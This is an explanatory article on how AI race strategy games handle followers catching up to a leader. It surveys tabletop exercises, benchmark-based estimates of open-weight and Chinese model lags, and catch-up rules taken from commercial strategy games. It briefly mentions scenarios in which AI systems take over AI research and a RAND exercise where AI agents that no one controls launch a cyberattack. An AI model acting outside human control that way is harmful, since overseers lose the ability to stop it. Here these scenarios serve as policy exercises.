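# Modeling capability diffusion and catch-up between rivals in AI strategy games

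## AI strategy games and why they need a rule for catching up

AI strategy games are exercises in which people play the companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI. Suppose that, early in a game, the player running one company assigns most of its researchers to a system that can do the work of the company's own engineers. The dice roll succeeds, and the referee announces that the system works. The player running a rival company then asks when that company will have one too. The referee has to answer, and both players' next decisions depend on the answer.

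Suppose each turn represents six months and one company's new system doubles its research speed. If the referee says a rival gets the system next turn, the first company does a year's worth of research at the old pace while the rival does six months' worth. It ends the turn half a year's work ahead, and both then move at the same speed. If the rival gets the system in a year, the lead comes to a full year's work, and everyone has two turns to sell, bargain, spy or call in a government. If the rival never gets it without building it themselves, the lead grows by another year's work every year, and the rest of the game is mostly about what the first company does with its position. The referee's answer chooses between three different games, quite possibly without the referee thinking of it as a rule.

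A catch-up rule is whatever a game uses to move followers toward the leader, whether it is written in the rulebook or is a habit of the referee's. The leader is the player who currently has the most capable AI, and a follower is any player behind it. The frontier is the capability of the most capable AI in existence, including models that a developer uses but has not released. The public frontier counts only released models. Racing means giving up safety or caution for speed because a rival might get there first. How long a lead lasts affects how much a player gains by winning the race.

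Diffusion is the passage of capability, or of the knowledge needed to build it, from one player to another, whether or not the first player intends it. A leader may release an open-weight model, whose weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) anyone can download and run. Its researchers may publish their methods. A follower may use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may hire people who know how the leader's systems work. It may steal the weights or the research behind them, or a government may do so on its behalf. It may also imitate the leader, since a follower who knows that an approach succeeded can stop spending effort on the ones that didn't.

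A follower also makes progress through its own research, which would continue even if nothing reached it from the leader. A game does well to model this research separately from diffusion, because complete secrecy would stop leaks but not the rival's own work. If a single number covers both, players can't learn how much secrecy helps the leader.

### What an adjudicator does

Most of these games are tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which people play decision-makers and a facilitator reports the results. They come from military wargaming. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places them between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, participants spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can take more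 than a week to play and a year to plan. A tabletop exercise fits into an afternoon, and the players' choices can still change the scenario.

The adjudicator is the person or rule that decides what a player's action achieves. In a small exercise, this is normally the facilitator, who also explains the game and keeps time. Larger games may have what wargamers call a white cell, one or more people who take part explicitly as adjudicators. This helps when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's impartiality. The game is played in turns, each representing a period of imagined time. In each turn, the players confer, commit to their actions, and then learn what happened.

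An adjudicator can roll dice, apply fixed rules or use judgement, and many games mix the three. Dice suit an effort that might fail, such as a research project or a theft. Fixed rules convert resources into results, so a given amount of money and number of researchers produce a set amount of progress. Judgement covers events the rules don't, such as two laboratories merging during the game. Any of the three can determine whether a follower catches up. The adjudicator can roll a die to decide whether the follower's spies succeed, apply a rule that gives every published discovery to all players after one turn, or announce that a rival has developed the same capability.

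Players can plan around a fixed rule, and a designer can change one number and run the game again. Judgement is more flexible, but it depends on the facilitator's own picture of how AI develops. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that outcomes in their early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to keep it accurate by following the research literature and asking players afterwards which rulings they disputed.

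The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, relies heavily on the game master's judgement. According to *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a set of design notes from 2026, it has three rounds and does not model resources. If the players who run OpenAI want to release a new model, they declare that they have, and the game master decides what happens next. Presumably a faction that was behind could also declare that it had caught up. The notes propose limiting what each faction can do by its stock of fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital, which would at least make catching up depend on resources.

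### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed. It began as free-form role-play, in which players chose their own roles and the facilitator determined the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator. A structured version followed in 2019. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the change was made because codified rules made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator.

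The early structured version that Avin and colleagues describe has eight roles: a president and a defence chief each for China and the United States, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory each for Tencent and Alphabet. The game centres on a technology tree, a chart on which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. Each technology comes with products and capabilities that a player can then develop. Every turn, each organisation divides a limited amount of "talent" between research, which advances along the tree, and development, which turns a technology into something usable. An organisation can do either in public or in private. The player rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project.

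Rolling one die per unit of talent to research a technology also strongly affects how long a follower takes to catch up. Avin and colleagues do not say which roll counts as success, but if any six does, a leader with four units of talent has about a 52% chance of getting the technology each turn, and a follower with two units has about a 31% chance. If both start together and keep rolling until they succeed, the leader needs 1.9 turns on average and the follower 3.3. At two years a turn, the follower arrives more than two and a half years later on average, even without diffusion. No rule sets this delay explicitly, and it would change if the designer used different dice. Players can also shift talent between organisations, so hiring directly changes the odds.

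Later versions keep this basic structure. In the tabletop game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, four teams play, two as states and two as multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team allots its research capacity and chooses up to two open-ended "policy actions", so players must prioritize. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. All teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Two companies can therefore unknowingly work on the same technology in the same turn, and a follower cannot respond to a breakthrough until the next turn. The companies in the game have also been updated to reflect current events. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as companies that players may represent, with Google or another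 firm added when there are more players.

According to CSER, a session lasts about four hours, has four to twelve players, and often covers ten to fourteen years in rounds of two years each. Rounds that long are too coarse to model diffusion well. If a follower should catch up after six months, the facilitator must either give it the technology within the same round, which erases the lead, or withhold it until the next round, which makes the lead up to four times too long.

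Catch-up in Intelligence Rising thus depends partly on written rules and partly on the facilitator's judgement. The tree and the dice govern each team's own research, but what passes between teams depends largely on open-ended actions, which the facilitator resolves. Avin and colleagues mention espionage and poaching talent among players' moves. Teams also choose whether to research in public or in private, but the 2020 account gives no rule for how soon a public result reaches the other teams. Published accounts describe the game's structure but don't include a complete rulebook, so an outside reviewer cannot check how a facilitator decides that a follower has caught up.

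### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. According to the group's *About Us* page, its tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of that scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, and the group had run it more than 30 times when it wrote the page.

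The most dramatic catching up in the exercise happens before play begins. Both sides start with the same model, so the gap between them is small and must come from computing power, staff and unfinished research. The organisers start in April 2027 because they regard it as the last point in their story that comes close to a robust prediction, and because they think it unlikely that any company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out. A designer who doubts the claim about security would need a different starting point.

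The scenario also sets how fast the frontier moves. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included the US President, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a dice roll. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A six-month delay therefore lasts a couple of rounds, whereas in Intelligence Rising it would fit within one.

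It is harder to establish what happens to followers after the opening. A facilitator from the project guides the session, and at least one participant found the guidance improvised. This player, who had taken part in both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise, commented on the 2026 design notes that they wished the results depended less on the game master's "quick ad-hoc calls". Another commenter asked for the rules, which the group has not published. People who want to run the exercise apply through a form. The scenario sets the starting gap and the pace of the frontier, but everything after that appears to depend on the facilitator's judgement, perhaps informed by private guidelines.

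### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which there is no race to win. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, on one common definition, an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In the runs it reports, the participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor who has convened them. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The group debates what is going on and recommends a course of action to the President. In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers,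 industry leaders, academics and international partners.

Both turns are written in advance. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues report on, a vast cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that no one controls. The second turn takes place one week after the first, which is too soon for any plausible diffusion rate to matter. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran a scenario closer to the subject of rivalry, Two Moonshots, six times and described it in *Infinite Potential*, another report in the same series. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it claims is AGI.

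The scenario in RAND's exercise fixes how catch-up happens. No participant plays the Chinese programme or the American company, and no dice decide which of them is ahead. Participants argue over whether an advantage from reaching AGI first would last, and the facilitator can let them disagree. This suits RAND's purpose, which is to learn what officials would want to know and have ready in a crisis. However, testing how a faster or slower follower would change the American response requires rewriting the briefing, because the exercise has no number for catch-up that can be adjusted.

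## Measuring the lead and setting the starting gap

The AI Futures Project's exercise gives both sides the same model at the start. A designer who wants one side to start behind has to choose the size of the gap. Published estimates range from under two to about ten months, and much of that spread comes from people measuring different things and calling them all "the gap".

### Three ways to state a lead

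The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on a capability scale, in points. If the leader stands at 160 and the follower at 148, the gap is 12 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability, which in this example is the time since the leader passed 148. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving today, which here is the time the follower needs to get from 148 to 160.

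L(t) is the leader's capability at time t, and F(t) is the follower's. The capability gap is L(t) − F(t). The calendar lag is t − s, where s is the date on which L(s) equalled F(t). The catch-up time is the smallest T for which F(t + T) equals L(t), with the leader frozen at L(t). Calendar lag and catch-up time can differ because the first depends on how fast the leader moved and the second on how fast the follower will move.

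Suppose the leader has gained 2 points a month for the past year, the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, and nothing diffuses. A designer who writes "the leader is six months ahead" could mean either row of this table:

| Meaning of "six months ahead" | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of calendar lag | 12 points | 6 months | 12 months |
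| Six months of catch-up time | 6 points | 3 months | 6 months |

Suppose the leader is considering a six-month pause to run safety tests. After the pause, it would still be 6 points ahead if the designer meant calendar lag, but the follower would have drawn level if the designer meant catch-up time. The phrase therefore leaves open whether caution would lose the leader its position, which is often what the players are there to argue about.

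Calendar lag can also shrink without the gap in points narrowing. If the leader had gained 4 points a month over the last three months, the same 12-point gap would be a lag of only three months, but the follower would still need a year to close it.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes a similar distinction between a backward-looking gap, the calendar lag, and a forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches today's best. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast. Such a forecast extends the follower's recent trend, which includes whatever the follower has been receiving from a leader that keeps advancing, so it still isn't quite a catch-up time.

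In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that when American companies consider slowing down, the important question is how the gap would change if they did. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. A follower that depends heavily on the leader could trail by only a few months and still need a long time to catch up once the leader stopped.

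### From benchmark scores to points and months

The most useful public scale for measuring a capability gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. The index uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which students answer different questions. Averaging the scores wouldn't work well, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them.

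The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then predicts the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an illustrative slope of 0.2, a model 7 points above the difficulty should score about 80%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. A benchmark that every model passes adds little information about the strongest models, and a missing score doesn't affect the estimates much.

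The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios, since the zero is arbitrary.

To convert points into months, a designer needs to know how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI found that the public frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap equals six months of progress at 14 points a year, but fourteen months at 6 points a year, so changing the frontier's speed during a game also changes how many months a gap represents.

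Real frontiers move in jumps, so the lag is less exact than the division suggests. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. The public frontier jumped past that score, from 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Kimi K3's lag is therefore 4.4 months counting from March or 5.3 months counting from February, which is the range scaling01 reports. Lines fitted through each country's best models give 6.1 months. Fitted lines depend less on when individual models happened to be released, but they would also hide a real break in the trend.

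Because capability jumps with each release, the lag also depends on the day you measure it. Between releases, a follower falls another month behind each month, at least if the leader has kept improving. The measured lag is smallest on the day of a follower's big release.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI has used the index several times to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months and about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of 4 months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

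The 2026 result puts the gap at 8 points and four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decide when an open model has caught up. For each day, they take the best open model and find the most recent record-holder that wasn't significantly better. To test this, they refit the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and treat the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. A model that is probably worse can pass this test. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

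Designers can keep the figures consistent by choosing either the starting gap in points or the lag in months, then calculating the other from the frontier's rate of progress. If the follower starts 8 points back and the frontier moves 14 points a year, the lag is about seven months, so announcing a four-month lag would contradict the other figures.

Lags in particular domains can be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capability in October 2026, when the best open-weight model in that domain was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open models also trailed by about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, it was about 44% seven months before the end of that period, so a model that far behind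 would fail more than half the time on a test where the leader succeeds 80% of the time.

A game whose players include criminals, activists or small states also needs a figure for how long a capability takes to reach players who have no data centre. Open-weight models are free to download, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A designer can treat this lag as a second delay.

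### Why the measures disagree

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (released on 24 April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June), show how much the estimated lag depends on the measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models' cyber capabilities for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The table below adds the lags that follow from the ECI's central estimates, counted from the first closed model to score at least as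 high.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | about 2 months | under 1 to 2 months (coding) |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Long simulated network attack (UK AISI) | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI; CAISI) | about 8 months | about 6 months |
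| ECI central estimates (Epoch AI) | 8.5 months | 7 months |

The lag for a single model can thus vary by a factor of four, and the choice of tests explains much of this. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing results and included private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of software problems, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 44% and 78%.

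A comparison of open and closed models across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. It measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open one does. In 2026 the open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

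The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train harder for public tests, or fail to keep the answers out of their training data. Faulty installations could also lower Chinese models' scores on private tests, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to stop the questions leaking. But installation faults can't fully explain the lag, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, reproduced one of the developer's own results as a check, and still estimated a lag of 8 months. Some private tests may also give closed models an advantage, which would make the lag look too long. For instance, OpenAI has had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

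A test's difficulty probably matters as well as its secrecy. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When both models score this close to 100%, the test can't show a large difference between them, even if neither was trained on the answers. Private test results are still the better guide for most games, because players usually want AI for new research or new attacks, where there are no existing answers to train on.

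Sources also disagree about how the gap has changed. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found the widest gap, 9.8 months, in December 2024, and gaps of roughly 2 to 3.5 months more recently. Release dates partly explain the disagreement. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December 2024. Less than four weeks later it released R1, a reasoning model, which crossed several thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed only 4.3 months earlier. The gap can therefore peak at V3 on one chart and reach its low point around R1 on a smoothed curve.

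The December peak is shaky because the current version of the Artificial Analysis index scores old models on today's hard tests, where they all do badly and their order is noisy. It puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which came out nearly ten months earlier. On the ECI, V3 scores more than 6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus and is only about three and a half months behind the first closed model at its level.

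Sources still disagree about whether the gap has widened or narrowed since early 2025, and the answer depends partly on what the index contains. scaling01 applied the same method to both indexes and found Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trend, but never do on the ECI trend. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can readily train for. The blogger treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right, so it would suit a game about market share better than one about which laboratory first automates its own research.

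The difference is also partly due to when the lag is measured. The chart by yaroslavvb measures it only on the days when record-setting open models are released, when it is shortest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the long waits between those releases. But even the ECI may overstate the capabilities of open models, since they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

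At least one careful measure shows the gap narrowing. UK AISI found open models 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capability in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. But the institute warned that the open models it tested hadn't yet had to match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

### Open against closed, China against America, second against first

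People often treat the lag of open-weight models as China's lag. In mid-2026 this did little harm, because the strongest open models were Chinese and Chinese companies published most of their strongest models. But until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, China's open models were well behind the best open models from elsewhere. The two categories still aren't identical. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, while the Chinese company Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing models during a game, the two lags would diverge immediately.

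Epoch AI's May 2026 result remains the latest broad average of how far open models trail closed ones, at 4 months under its lenient test and 6 under its strict one. In July, Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, the best closed model then on the index. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months.

CAISI estimated that China trailed the United States by about 8 months overall based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by about 6 based on GLM-5.2. Two individual model results don't establish a trend. Kimi K3 then prompted a burst of claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps.

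A week later, a joint test by the British and American institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put Kimi K3 clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the American frontier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

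The same thing happened with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat both American models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. But it trailed them on ExploitBench, which requires a working attack. In October, Epoch AI's broader cyber index placed it 6 to 7 months behind. That is the most recent measured lag for both China and open models, though it covers only cyber capabilities. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a starting gap unless the game is about the specific skill it tests.

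Some published figures give the gap as a percentage instead of a lag. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference in October at about 3%. On the ECI, Kimi K3 also scored about 3% below Claude Fable 5, which represented more than four months of progress at the frontier. If Epoch AI had set its anchors at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same two models would differ by 8%. Designers should not use percentages to set the starting gap, because they depend on how the scale is anchored.

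Other figures are forecasts. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. The blogger scaling01 fitted trend lines that have China reaching the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. The blogger describes this as a forward-looking gap of 11 months, counting from that model's launch in April 2026. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the gap is less than eight months. Anyone who uses a forward-looking figure should check which date it is counted from.

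The gap between the first and second companies is usually smaller, and the leader changes. In scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.7. Each score has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, so the companies were effectively level. In late April, the same data showed OpenAI almost 6 points ahead of Anthropic.

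These scores also show how long it takes another company to match a record. Google took 3.4 months to beat OpenAI's o1 and the same time to beat GPT-5. Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro in less than seven weeks. On central estimates, no other company matched OpenAI's o3 for seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within a fifth of a point after three. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, so it was evidently usually in front despite being matched every few months.

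Further down the ranking, a developer's nationality is a weak guide to its model's score. Google's best model in the September data scored 157.1, slightly less than Kimi K3. A game that gives three American companies a single "American" score would not show this.

### Choosing the starting values

Setting the starting gap begins with identifying the two players. If they are governments, the designer should decide whether each can use its country's best model or only what a particular company will supply. If they are companies, each should have its own score. A player who depends on open-weight models should start at the open-weight level, and one with only ordinary computers should start as much as a year behind.

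The designer then chooses the domain. General capability is adequate for most games about a race to advanced AI. A game about cyberattacks should use cyber results, for which 4, 6 and 7 months are reasonable low, middle and high values. Tests of long tasks are preferable if the players will run whole operations, though UK AISI regards its longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

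Choose the measure last, and use it for every player. Calendar lag is the easiest to compare with published evidence, but the capability gap is the easiest to run a game with. A designer can look up the lag, multiply it by the frontier's monthly speed and write the resulting scores on the players' sheets. The catch-up time then follows from those scores and the catch-up rule, and shouldn't be set separately. For general capability at the end of 2026, these starting values fit the evidence, with points calculated at 14 a year:

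| Pair | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed model | 3 months (3.5 points) | 6 months (7 points) | 10 months (12 points) |
| China and the United States | 3 months (3.5 points) | 6 months (7 points) | 9 months (10.5 points) |
| Second and first company | 0 months (level) | 3 months (3.5 points) | 7 months (8 points) |

The low values in the first two rows follow the Artificial Analysis index, and the middle values follow the ECI and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. The high value for open models comes from private benchmarks. The high value for China is just above CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the top of the range Ahmed mentions. For companies, the range runs from the tie in September to the seven months that o3 held its record. The middle values are a judgement, and a designer should update them before each series of games because developers release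 new models every few weeks.

The facilitator can run the game, or at least its opening turns, with all three values for the starting gap. If the players' decisions don't change, the choice of value matters little. If they do, the facilitator should tell the players afterwards that the result depended on that choice. The length of a turn limits how much precision is useful. Intelligence Rising has two-year rounds, so every value in the table is less than half a round.

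These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, so the true lead may be larger. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimates about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, when the best public model scored 156.2. If the version they had was already that good, which isn't certain, Anthropic was almost 5 points above the public frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached that level publicly two months later. A designer using February's public scores would have made OpenAI the leader, perhaps wrongly.

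The public gap understates the lead only when the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower, or gains more in the meantime. If both hold their models back for two months and progress at the same speed, the delays cancel and the public gap is accurate. American companies probably hold models back longer than Chinese ones, and scaling01 suggests that the American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the measured gap. A sensible allowance adds one or two months to the high value for China and for open-weight models, and leaves the middle value unchanged unless the scenario gives the leader a secret model. In that case, the secret model goes on the leader's sheet with its own score, and the other players see only the public model.

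## Choosing the catch-up rule

The catch-up rule determines how the gap between players changes after the first turn. Two games with the same starting gap but different rules can diverge as soon as a player pauses, speeds up or tightens security. Designers of strategy games have tried many rules, often to keep weaker players in contention, and economists have modelled the same process between countries. Most rules belong to one of four families: a fixed delay, a discount on technology that others already have, background spread that depends on what the receiver can absorb, and closing a share of the gap each month.

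We can compare the catch-up rules using the same two players. The leader gains g = 2 points a month, and the follower gains r = 1.2 points a month from its own research. G is the capability gap between them. These values are not estimates; they were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A fixed delay

The simplest rule gives the follower whatever the leader had w months ago:

F(t) = L(t − w)

With a delay of four months, the follower trails by 8 points as long as the leader keeps its pace. If the leader stops, the follower continues at the leader's old pace and catches up four months later. The catch-up time equals the delay, so the facilitator can apply the rule by writing "rivals get this on turn 5" on a card.

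This rule works badly when players try to change their position. The formula leaves out the follower's own research, so a follower who closes their laboratory or doubles its staff still receives every advance on the same schedule. No follower can overtake the leader. If the facilitator rewards a successful theft by cutting the delay from four months to one, the follower immediately gains 6 points.

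Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled how quickly managers and farmers take up new techniques. Their first model used a fixed delay, shorter where people are better educated, but they were unhappy with it for similar reasons. They thought it unreasonable for the delay to be the same however profitable the technique was, and somewhat unrealistic for more education to shorten it immediately.

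A softer version lets players decide how long to wait. Imperialism Remake's *Research*, part of the design document for a strategy game, gives each technology a starting year, after which its price halves every 20 years. A player who waits 40 years pays a quarter of the original price. The starting year is fixed in the rules, so nothing the leader does affects it. An AI game could instead start the price decline when the leader succeeds. Followers would still choose how long to wait, but the timing of their discount would depend on the leader.

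### A discount on what others already have

Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*, makes a technology cheaper to research once other players know it. Its players call this "tech leakage". In fomalhaut's *adjustable technology leak rate*, a thread on the game's forum, a player called vodot posted the lines of code that do it. Under the weakest of the three leakage settings, the game computes

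price = base price × (N − k) / N

where N is the number of players still alive and k is the number who know the technology and with whom the researching player has an embassy. In vodot's example, four players out of ten know a technology and the researcher has embassies with three of them, so the price falls by 30%.

Suppose four companies play, each with an embassy to all the others. A technology normally takes 100 research points. The leader already has it, and the three followers start work on the same day at different speeds. The requirement for followers is 75 points at first, then drops to 50 when one follower finishes and to 25 when two have finished.

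| Follower's research per month | Months needed without leakage | Months needed with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 points | 20 | 10 |
| 2 points | 50 | 12.5 |

The slowest follower saves three quarters of its time and the fastest saves one quarter. This keeps a casual game lively but is strange in a game about an AI race, where the leader mostly worries about the closest rival.

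The size of the gap doesn't enter the formula either. When one player in four has the technology, a follower that earns 1.2 points a month from research effectively gains 1.6, so a leader that gains 2 keeps pulling ahead. Once two of the four players have each technology, the same follower effectively gains 2.4 and catches up. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends on how many other players are close to the leader.

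The discount also depends on how many people are playing. If the organiser adds four players who never do research, such as a president, a journalist and two regulators, the discount from one knowledgeable rival falls from 25% to 12.5%. Designers who use this rule in an AI game should count only the players who develop AI.

Freeciv Wiki's *Technologies* describes one Freeciv setting that halves the research needed for a technology when every nation knows it, with proportionately smaller reductions when fewer do. The page adds that this leakage puts players who rush ahead at a relative disadvantage, since the first to learn a technology gets no reduction. Freeciv21's *Effects*, documentation for a related game, includes a "Tech_Parasite" effect, which gives a player any advance that a set number of others already know. This effect uses a threshold instead of a discount, and it benefits even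 a player who does no research.

Discounts also save more on harder technologies. Corbeau's *Qs*, another forum thread, contains the full price formula for version 2.6. The base price rises roughly as the 1.5 power of the number of earlier technologies required. With a base cost of 100 and no other modifiers, a 25% discount saves 35 points on an entry-level technology and 800 on one with 15 requirements.

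Players soon learn to exploit the rule. In *Multi-shot Diplomats/Explorers in civ2civ3 considered harmful*, a forum thread about one set of Freeciv rules, a player observed that the 30 production points spent on an embassy are negligible compared with what it saves through leakage. Discounts also reveal information. The Freeciv bug report *Techleak can create game altering UI mishaps* describes people clicking through the list of technologies to gather "world intel" from the discounts. In a game with internal models, every player could infer from a discount on "automated researcher" that somebody had secretly built one. The facilitator could apply the discount only to capabilities that have become public, or keep the discounts hidden.

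A mod for *Civilization IV* ties the discount to diplomacy. According to MNAI's *Technology propagation*, two players must have an agreement, not just contact, before technology spreads between them. Closer agreements let more through: 15% for a right of passage, 45% for open borders, and another 15 points for an embassy, up to a maximum total bonus. This suits a game in which allied governments share research. One commenter objected that diffusion weakens the choice to specialise, because a player who commits to one line of research still gets the others at a discount. The developer agreed but still preferred diffusion to letting players trade technologies, which could turn a laggard into a scientific giant within a few turns.

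### Spread that depends on the receiver

In Paradox Interactive's *Victoria 3*, a game about the nineteenth century, countries gain technologies through their own research and through spread from other countries. According to its developers, one technology is always spreading to each country in each of three categories: production, military and society. The player doesn't choose which one, and another country must already have invented it. It spreads faster where more people can read and more slowly where the state censors speech.

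Literacy also caps how much "innovation", which universities produce, a country can direct at a technology it chooses. Gameplay Tips' *Victoria 3*, a player's guide, gives the cap as 50 points a week plus up to 150 for full literacy. A country with 60% literacy and 200 points of innovation can direct 140 of them. The other 60 speed up the spread of foreign technology, so extra universities can help a country that is behind catch up but never put it in the lead. The guide gives a maximum of 100 points a week for ordinary spread, and a further 25% for countries that protect free speech.

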